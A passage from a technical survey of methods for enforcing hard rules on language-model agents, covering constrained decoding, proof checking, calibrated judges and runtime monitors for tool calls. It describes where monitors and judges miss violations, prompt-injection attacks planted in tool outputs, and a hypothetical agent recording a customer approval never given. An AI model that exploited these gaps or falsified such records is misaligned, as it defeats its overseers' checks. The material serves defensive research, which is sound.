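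None of this breaks the constraint, but it can make the controller less useful. In the VirtualHome test, masking achieved the goal in 81.7% of tasks, while lookahead achieved it in 90.4% using the same rules. A search through the permitted plans without any language model reached 83.8%, so masking lost the benefit of using a language model. The method for robot movements has the same problem because it minimizes the change at each step separately rather than over the whole run.

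Computing $h$ exactly is generally impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards outputs until one is valid. It is exact but can be very slow. In one example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were valid, or about 250 attempts for each usable one. The method proposed in that paper instead revises a valid output repeatedly, so that the results approach the correct distribution. ASAp, an earlier method by Park and colleagues, uses past attempts to improve its estimate of $h$. Both methods require extra runs of the model for every output.

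Meta-Ctrl estimates $h$ with a much smaller statistical model that imitates the language model, which requires memory and some training. A crude version that treated all continuations as equally likely worked about as well in VirtualHome. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the model to score highly with the mask on. This requires access to the model's weights, and it adapts the model to the task without restoring its original output distribution.

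The distortion can help. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that if the model's reasoning is held fixed, constraining only the final answer generally improves it, because the mask moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. Constraining the reasoning helps only under additional conditions. Developers should therefore probably let the model reason unconstrained and apply the mask when the tool call begins.

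### Outputs that never finish

A mask that keeps every unfinished output valid so far doesn't ensure that the output will end. If a format allows any number of spaces between two fields, the model can write spaces until it runs out of tokens. So *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraint "upon termination". *Breaking the Space Barrier* gives a stronger guarantee, that outputs are valid under any token limit long enough for a valid output. A mask can do this by also removing tokens that would leave too few remaining tokens to finish.

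Dead ends are harder to avoid. In one of Nagy and colleagues' tests without type rules, a model declared a variable constant and later changed it. ChopChop would block the change but not the earlier declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. By then the code follows a design that can't work, and the model tends to fill the remaining space with comments, blank lines or endless arithmetic. Maghera and colleagues found that once the model had written the asterisk that reads from a pointer, it almost always got stuck, because no pointer it could name was known to be safe.

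*Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) maintains a graph of the unfinished program and checks it against the rules. This raised the share of programs that satisfied every rule to 73–80%, compared with 49–61% for a grammar alone. The paper suggests that dead ends cause the remaining failures and that backtracking would help. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) provides several search methods that can return to an earlier point and try another branch.

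An unfinished tool call is not a violation as long as the runtime discards it. What each method guarantees depends partly on whether it can fail to finish:

| Method | Type of guarantee | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar masking | Conditional on termination, or absolute if the mask respects a feasible token limit | None |
| Type and scope rules (Li and colleagues) | Conditional on termination | None |
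| ChopChop | Conditional on termination | The final check is sound |
| AGDecode, conservative mode | Conditional on termination | The solver's answers are correct |
| AGDecode, speculative mode | None until a later query verifies the text | The solver's answers are correct |
| Meta-Ctrl | Absolute for the rules it encodes | A valid plan exists within 40 actions, and the robot's starting information is correct |
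| Temporal-logic shaping (Yüksel and Aksaray) | Absolute | The robot moves as predicted, and the backup controller can succeed from the start |

All of these guarantees also assume that the specification is correct and the software has no bugs. They are not probabilistic, because random sampling only chooses among permitted outputs.

### Checkers that reject good programs

An incomplete checker can cause more failures than it prevents. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a TypeScript type checker that Mündler and colleagues built to run during decoding. Six models attempted 159 programming problems at three temperatures, ten times each. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and temperature, significantly more programs passed their tests with the checker off. For example, turning the checker on lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's pass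 rate from 82.3% to 72.3% at the lowest temperature.

The checker doesn't support some ordinary features of TypeScript, such as calling a function that the program defines further down. One model began to call a function named isPalindrome before defining it. The checker blocked the name after "is", and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints. It was also not perfectly sound, because 0.69% of constrained outputs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens.

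Nagy and colleagues had tested the same checker with better results. Programs compiled in 1,035 of 1,080 runs, compared with 781 without constraints. But they had selected problems solvable with a small part of TypeScript, and they counted every program that compiled, whether or not it passed tests.

To isolate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files that a grammar can cover completely. They then changed one detail of the grammar and forbade the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file:

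| Model | No grammar | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot but didn't help the strongest, because the strongest rarely made format errors. However, banning a single optional space caused 97% of the strongest model's runs to hit the token or time limit. Training can reduce the mismatch between what a model normally writes and what the constraint allows. After Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for writing programs that the type checker accepts, its constrained score on the programming problems rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained 82.0%. For tool calls, it is easier to write a grammar that accepts every harmless variation the model normally uses.

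### Closed models

Masking requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, or at least control over the sampler. Chen, Hernández López and Babikian left closed models out of their test because the companies that run them don't provide the full probabilities. The experiments with ChopChop, AGDecode and Meta-Ctrl also used open models, most of them small and, by late 2026, old. Little is therefore known about how much these methods would help a frontier model.

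Model providers can run constrained decoding on their own servers, and Li and colleagues note that OpenAI uses it for structured output. Customers can then fix the format of a tool call and the values in a list, but they can't connect a solver or a model of the booking system to the sampler. Rules that depend on outside state can therefore be checked only after the model has finished writing.

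## Checking finished outputs

Checking a finished output requires only the model's text, so it also works with closed models. How reliably a pass shows compliance depends on the kind of check.

Sound verifiers pass an output only if it satisfies the specification. A type checker, for example, rejects a program that uses text where it needs a number. A solver can search for an input that makes a program break a rule, and pass the program only after ruling out every such input. A proof checker confirms that each step of a written proof follows. Tests, by contrast, run the program on chosen inputs, so a pass covers only those inputs. A judge estimates whether an output breaks a rule. Judges can handle rules that nobody knows how to write as a specification, such as a ban on misleading customers, but they miss some violations and block some permitted outputs.

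### Check and retry

A common arrangement is to check each output and ask the model for another if the check blocks it. Let $p$ be the probability that an output contains a violation, $b$ the check's miss rate and $a$ its false-block rate. With $p$ = 5% and $a$ = $b$ = 10%, each attempt ends in one of four ways:

| | Check passes the output | Check blocks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | $pb$ = 0.5% | $p(1-b)$ = 4.5% |
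| No violation | $(1-p)(1-a)$ = 85.5% | $(1-p)a$ = 9.5% |

Only outputs in the first column leave the system. If the attempts are independent, every retry has the same chances as the first attempt, so the share of violations among accepted outputs is

$$\frac{pb}{pb+(1-p)(1-a)} = \frac{0.005}{0.005+0.855} \approx 0.6\%$$

The check therefore cuts the violation rate from 5% to about 0.6%. It blocks 14% of attempts, and two-thirds of the blocked outputs contain no violation.

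A check helps only if it passes violations less often than it passes permitted outputs, which means $b < 1-a$. A low miss rate alone doesn't ensure this. A check that blocks 90% of outputs at random misses only 10% of violations, but 5% of the outputs it passes are still violations. To reduce the violation rate among accepted outputs to one in 100,000 in the example above, with false blocks still at 10%, the check could miss only about one violation in 5,800.

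Retries can also make things worse when the model's failures are systematic. Suppose the model always breaks the rule on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, and the check makes a fresh random error on each attempt. On a bad input, every retry gives the check another chance to miss:

| Attempts allowed | Violations among accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% |

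If retries are unlimited, a fallible check achieves nothing, because every bad input eventually gets through. Developers who use one should therefore limit retries.

With a sound verifier, $b$ is zero, so the accepted rate is zero for any $p$ and any number of retries. But the system may return nothing. If a quarter of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, ten in a row will fail 5.6% of the time. If the model never writes a valid output for some input, or the verifier rejects all the valid ones, more attempts won't help.

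### Proving that a program keeps a rule

Suppose a controller writes a function that decides whether the airline may cancel a booking. The function goes through the booking's segments one by one, returns "false" as soon as it meets a flown one, and returns "true" if it reaches the end. The first step in a proof is to write the specification:

$$\forall B:\ \text{mayCancel}(B) = \text{true} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{no segment of } B \text{ has been flown}$$

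The second step is to define what the program means with a semantics, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The third step is the proof, which needs a loop invariant because the function contains a loop. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is "no segment examined so far has been flown". It holds at the start because the function has examined nothing yet. Each pass preserves it because the function stops and returns "false" if the next segment has been flown. If the loop reaches the end, the function has examined every segment, so none has been flown and "true" is correct. The proof covers bookings of any length, including those a test suite might omit.

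In the last step, a proof checker confirms the argument line by line. Some languages automate part of the work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that Dafny gives a solver the conditions to prove, but programmers often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints. Full written proofs are longer. In CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

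Language models now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing suits them well because a nonsensical proof does no harm. The checker rejects it, and the model has to try again. This is check-and-retry with a checker that almost never accepts an invalid proof.

Google DeepMind applied the same steps to the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes specifications with human guidance, a semantics for ARM machine code, and a team of agents that search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if the small core of the proof checker Lean confirms it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and semantics. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines and the checker,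 because an error anywhere else would make the proof fail.

A proof gives less assurance when nobody has reviewed the part it depends on. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote Anthropic's software kit for building agents as a formal model. The exercise led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. But a proof about such a model applies to the actual code only if the model matches the code, and it covers only the properties in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus therefore consider the exercise a good way to find bugs, but not yet a way to show that the code is correct.

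### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest set of proofs so far covers ordinary open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of the library.

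According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team used software to convert the existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

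EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a theorem that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. This means it does not crash, make a memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a buffer) or fail an assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). The theorem applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. It does not cover parts of a library that the entry point never uses.

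| | Passing fuzz tests | No-crash proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The ones the fuzzer tried | Every input under 64 MB |
| Failures covered | Crashes, memory errors, failed assertions | The same |
| Where the program runs | On a real machine | In a model of RISC-V and Linux |
| Wrong answers without a crash | Usually undetected | Not ruled out |

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even a fuzzer that has run for years has tried almost none of them. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired versions of the code. Tests have the advantage over proofs that they run on real machines, so they can expose a mistake in the model that a proof relies on.

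The proofs concern compiled code, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. But a proof for RISC-V doesn't cover the same library compiled for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof from later the same month that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

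The last row of the table is the bigger limitation for hard constraints. A program that never crashes but always cancels flown bookings would satisfy a no-crash theorem and still break the airline's rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bugs for behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that automated tools rarely detect them. Ruling them out requires a specification of what the program should do. OpenNET mentions one such proof from the same project, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. For an agent, the equivalent would be a proof that a program it has written never cancels a flown booking. Some systems verify plans in this way.

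### How judges trade misses for false blocks

Some rules can't be fully formalized. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient, but a judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data. The paper presents a theorem about which policies a check on each action can enforce, and also works out what such a judge can achieve. Ray's judges assess one proposed action at a time, but the same statistical analysis applies to a finished answer or program.

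A judge typically returns a score, and the developer blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for permitted actions and on 2.5 for violations. It is a good judge, since it would rank a random violation above a random permitted action 96% of the time. These are some of the thresholds a developer could choose:

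| Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations among accepted outputs if $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 43% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.02% |

A developer can't escape this trade-off by processing the same information more cleverly. Ray shows this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. The best rule calculates how much more likely the available information would be if the action were a violation than if it were permitted, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. At any given miss rate, no other rule using the same information has fewer false blocks, however many models or prompts it combines.

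Giving a judge more information can improve the trade-off. One of Ray's tests used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge given only the call could do no better than guess. When the judges were also told where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same score in the rest.

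### Calibrating a judge

A developer can use conformal calibration to choose a threshold that guarantees a miss rate at or below a target $\tau$. The judge scores $n$ known violations, and the developer sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)\tau$ rounded down. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

A new violation gets through only if it scores below the threshold. If it resembles the calibration violations, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ places among and around theirs, and $k$ of those places lie below the threshold. So

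$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \tau$$

The argument works for any judge, because a poor one gets a threshold that blocks more permitted actions. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can leave the true miss rate above the target.

If $(n+1)\tau$ is less than 1, then $k$ is zero and the method blocks everything. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 known violations. For episodes of up to 20 actions, Ray divides the target by 20 to keep the share of episodes with a missed violation below 5%. The resulting target of 0.25% per action requires at least 399 known violations. With the artificial judge, 4.86% of episodes had a missed violation, which is within the 5% target. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division, but it requires future episodes as a whole to resemble the calibration episodes.

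The method's main assumption is that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. Specifically, they must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint probability. Like a bound from clean test runs, the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change or if somebody manipulates the text the judge reads.

This assumption is hardest to meet for the rarest violations. Certifying a miss rate of one in 5,800, as in the earlier example, would take about 5,800 known violations. A controller that seldom breaks rules won't produce that many, and violations invented by a developer may not resemble real ones.

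### Tests of 23 judges

Ray had 23 judges rate the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. The judges included open models, closed models and dedicated safety classifiers. Ninety-seven of the instructions were ordinary user requests, and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray measured each judge by its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen user request, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

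At a 5% target, calibration set every judge's threshold to block everything. This reflects the amount of data more than the quality of the judges, because Ray calibrated on half of the 35 violations at a time, and 17 or 18 are too few for a 5% target.

The results at looser targets are more informative about the judges. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted items. If 5% of outputs were violations, a system with those error rates would need almost five attempts per accepted output, and 0.23% of accepted outputs would be violations. At a 20% target, Gemma missed 13.8% of violations, but the test contained so few violations that its true miss rate could have been as high as 26.4%. No other judge scored significantly better than Gemma overall, but the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 in the area under the curve, so this doesn't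 show that the judges were equally good.

The judges saw only a line of instruction, without the resulting tool call or the task history, which probably made violations harder to detect. On a separate set of 60 actions with full tool calls, a 7B judge calibrated to a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. A 3B judge at the same target blocked 58% of them. The 0.66 to 0.86 range is therefore not an upper limit for judges in general.

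Ray also placed judges in front of a working agent, a 7B model run locally, and put the agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each condition. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out instructions planted in a tool's output.

| | No judge | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25% | 24% | 18% |

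The 3B judge stopped most attacks mainly by blocking most calls. Blocking 78% of calls at random would have left about ten successful attacks, if each needed only one call, so the judge did better than chance, but not by much. The 7B judge interfered far less, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, although some may reflect ordinary variation between runs. If blocking changes later behavior, a judge's scores on a fixed list of actions can't fully predict how well it will protect a running agent. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a judge, so the figures may not apply to a frontier model.

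### Why more judges may not help

A developer might try to reduce misses by using several judges and blocking an output if any of them flags it. If three judges each miss 10% of violations independently, all three will miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. But suppose 5% of violations are of a kind that none of the judges can recognize, and each judge independently misses enough of the others to bring its total to 10%:

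| Number of judges | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, shared blind spot | False-block rate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |

With a shared blind spot, the miss rate cannot fall below 5%, and every extra judge adds false blocks. Ray gives the limits for any pattern of errors. For two judges with 10% error rates, the combined miss rate can be from 0% to 10% and the combined false-block rate from 10% to 20%. In the worst case, the judges miss the same violations but falsely block different outputs. In the check-and-retry example, 0.65% of accepted outputs would then contain violations, slightly more than with one judge.

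Judges are likely to miss the same violations when they have learned from similar text or all lack the same fact. If none of ten judges can see whether a customer has already flown, all ten will miss a cancellation that is forbidden for that reason. A judge built on the same model that writes the outputs may also misread the policy in the same way, and its miss rate on the resulting violations will be higher than on a general test set. Developers can measure the overlap by giving all the judges the same labeled violations and counting how many of them all the judges miss. A second judge is most useful when it has information that the first one lacks, such as the booking record.

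## Runtime monitors for tool calls

A runtime monitor is an ordinary program that checks each proposed tool call before the tool runs. Like other checks on finished text, it works with closed models. It also keeps its own record of the episode, so compacting the model's context can't remove a rule or an earlier result from that record.

### How a monitor handles a call

A monitor repeats the same steps for every call:

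1. Intercept the call before it reaches the tool runner.
2. Look up any current facts that the rules mention, such as a booking's purchase time.
3. Add the proposed call to the history so far and test the rules on the result.
4. If every rule holds, let the call run, then store the call and its output in the history.
5. If a rule fails, keep the call from running. The monitor can tell the model why, ask it for another call, or put a permitted call in its place.

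The history should contain only calls that ran. Otherwise a blocked payment would use up part of a spending limit.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel bookings A and B. The customer bought both nine hours ago and has already flown the first segment of B. Here is how a monitor would apply the two airline rules:

| Proposed call | What the monitor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel A | No flown-status check on A in the history | Block |
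| Check that A is unflown | No rule restricts this call | Allow (returns "true") |
| Cancel A | Check on A returned "true", purchase nine hours ago | Allow |
| Cancel B | The only check was on A | Block |
| Check that B is unflown | No rule restricts this call | Allow (returns "false") |
| Cancel B | Check on B returned "false" | Block |

The customer may now insist that nobody has used booking B, and the model may treat this as true. The monitor doesn't read the conversation, so its decision stays the same.

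This design has one gap. If the customer boards a flight between the check and the cancellation, the history still contains a "true" result, and the monitor allows a cancellation that the airline forbids. The monitor can narrow the gap by looking up the flown status itself when the agent proposes the cancellation. To close it completely, the booking system would have to lock the record until the cancellation goes through.

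### What a monitor can enforce

As Ray recounts, Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to halting a program can enforce only safety properties. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata, which can hold actions back and reinsert them later, can enforce more.

A monitor for tool calls can refuse one call and let the agent continue, but it can't undo a payment that has gone through. Ray calls such a monitor a gate and sets two requirements for it. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the model outputs. It is transparent if it never changes or blocks any action in a sequence that complies with the policy. A gate that blocks everything is sound for a rule such as "never cancel a flown booking", but it isn't transparent.

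Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the history and the facts available to it, whether a sequence of actions has already broken the policy. If both conditions hold, the gate is simple to build. It blocks exactly those actions that would complete a violation, so it prevents every violation and never blocks a compliant sequence.

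A proof by contradiction shows that a gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties. Suppose a gate meets both for some other kind of policy. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the policy, even though every finite beginning of it could still continue in a compliant way. Now suppose the actions in that sequence are proposed one at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the new one, also begin some compliant sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow the new action. The whole sequence therefore takes effect, and the gate isn't sound. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices faces the same limit.

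Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate has to allow or block a payment as soon as the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

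A developer can sometimes get the same effect by splitting the payment tool into one call that drafts a payment and another that sends it. "Never send a payment before its confirmation" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. The split won't work if the agent needs the receipt before it can confirm.

Many useful policies are safety properties that take little memory to check. Ray's examples include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. The first requires storing a running total for each recipient each day, and the second requires storing only whether the user has revoked access.

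Analysing a set of rules in advance can be much harder. A developer might want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a developer could write a rule that blocks something only if a given program eventually halts, and no general method can predict whether a program will halt. A program can answer the question if counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed limit. Once a counter has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, so there are finitely many cases to check.

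### Trigger rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for monitor rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In this language, the rule about flown trips might look like this:

```
rule @flown_trip
trigger cancel_reservation
check !confirmed_unflown
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `confirmed_unflown` is a function that the developer writes. A rule can also respond to a change in the environment, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, or to the agent finishing its task.

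A monitor can respond to a violation in four ways: stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, ask the user, or have a language model reconsider the step. The last two don't guarantee compliance, because a user may approve a transfer to the wrong person and a model that reconsiders can make the same mistake again.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action in ten categories of household robot task, and every traffic violation in a set of simulated driving scenarios. It added only milliseconds to each decision. The figure for code is probably lower because a program can do damage in many ways, and a condition that looks for known destructive commands will miss some others.

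Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For household robots, 95.6% of what these rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71.0% of the hazards. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. AgentSpec applied the rules exactly as written, so the missed hazards and violations were due to the rules themselves.

### Temporal rules in Agent-C

The rule language of Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built, is designed for rules about the order of calls. It can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current state of the tools. Both airline rules fit into one statement:

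```
before(
  cancel(id = b), True,
  f: no_flown(id = c),
  c == b && output(f) == "true" && state(hours_since_purchase(b)) <= 24
)
```

This is He and colleagues' formula about flown trips in Agent-C's notation, with the 24-hour limit added. `True` means the rule applies to every cancellation.

Agent-C translates the rules and the history into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the history with that call added has at least one possible continuation that complies with the rules. Requiring every continuation to comply would force the monitor to block every call, because the agent could always break a rule later.

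If the solver doesn't confirm the call, Agent-C discards it and tries again. With an open model, it can regenerate from an earlier point in the call, but with a closed model it has to request a whole new reply. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's context instead of running a tool.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. By induction, every call in the episode complies. The language also has an "after" form, for rules such as "after opening a file, close it". As Ray's theorem would suggest, the monitor can't force the agent to close the file. If the agent stops without closing it, Agent-C marks the episode as ending in an error, and the guarantee for complete episodes doesn't apply.

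The tests used the 165 original τ-bench tasks and 34 new ones in which the customer pushes for something forbidden. With Agent-C, every model complied in 100% of episodes. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 77.4% of episodes overall and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Both models complied about 86% of the time on the original tasks, but on the new ones Claude complied 35% of the time and GPT-5 75%.

Agent-C also slightly raised the share of original tasks that the agents completed without a violation. According to the conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues, it rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Another version of the paper gives higher figures, but the abstract's figures are the ones that match the paper's separate retail and airline results.

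The gains were larger for weaker models. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the original tasks. DynaGuard is a judge model that reads the policy in English:

| Safeguard | Shop: rules kept | Shop: completed within the rules | Airline: rules kept | Airline: completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
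| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C but failed to enforce some of the limits on cancellations. Kamath and colleagues argue that its rules can't refer to the state of the tools. However, developers write AgentSpec's conditions as functions, and such a function could apparently look up a booking. The failures may therefore be partly due to how the team wrote the AgentSpec rules.

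With the smaller Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of the shop tasks when it could go back partway through a call and 36.5% when it had to request whole new replies. It kept the rules in every episode under both methods, so the guarantee comes from the check and not from how the model produces another call.

### What 100% conformance means

The 100% figure means that no tested episode broke the rules as the team had encoded them. On its own, a clean run on 199 tasks would support a bound of about 1.5% on the violation rate. The proof extends the result to untested episodes, provided that its premises hold:

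- Every call that matters goes through the monitor.
- The encoded rules match the intended policy.
- The functions that look up the tools' state return correct values, and no other process changes that state. Kamath and colleagues state the second part as an assumption, but in a real airline many people and programs change bookings at once.
- The solver's answers are correct.

A conforming agent can still break the policy. For example, one encoded rule requires the agent to get the customer's explicit approval before it changes an order. The monitor can't tell from the tool calls whether the customer said yes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record the approval, and the monitor checks for that call. If the agent records an approval that the customer never gave, the monitor still counts the episode as conforming.

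### Simple gates for the airline

A monitor can be ordinary code, with no solver or special language. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short Python checks for the τ²-bench airline. The checks block cancellations that the policy forbids, baggage changes that break the allowance, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

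With gpt-4o-mini as the agent and no checks, 78% of failures were silent, in that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. An operator who looked only for error messages would have missed them. Not all of these failures were rule violations, since booking the wrong flight can also leave the database wrong without causing an error.

The team ran all 50 tasks five times with and without the checks, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task:

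| | Without checks | With checks | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 points (4.0 to 21.2) |
| Replication | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 points (4.1 to 21.3) |

The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent's chance of solving the same task five times in a row also rose, from 8% to 26%.

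The checks work because they read the database instead of relying on what the customer says. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

Some checks were much better than others. Reddy and colleagues audited them by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as correct if the solution also avoided that call. They also audited a fifth check, on the cheapest tickets, which they left out of the main experiment.

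| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Cheapest tickets | 18 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage check blocked 40 legitimate calls and only two forbidden ones. If a deterministic check's rule is wrong, it can therefore block legitimate calls far more often than a decent judge would, and it will make the same mistake every time.

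Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the 12-point gain. It was the only one of the five checks whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was just 2 points. So the audit shows that this check was accurate, but not how much of the gain it caused.

The evidence that the checks help is weaker for gpt-5.2, a more capable model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the team didn't replicate the result. The checks still blocked calls in 43 of the 250 runs. On three tasks, the checks blocked at least one call and the success rate fell.

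The replication used the same 50 tasks as the first experiment, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would help. The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and it was 30 points on eight tasks selected for this kind of failure.

The checks did not help where the tools already enforced their own rules. In the τ²-bench shop, for example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to cancel a shipped order. With a set of checks for eight shop tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, although a bug in the checks also blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. On 200 tasks from BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, a check never blocked anything.

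These checks fail open. If a check's code crashes, the software logs the error and lets the call through. This avoids needless blocks, but a bug in a check can let a violation through. A monitor for hard constraints should fail closed, as Agent-C does when its solver times out.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

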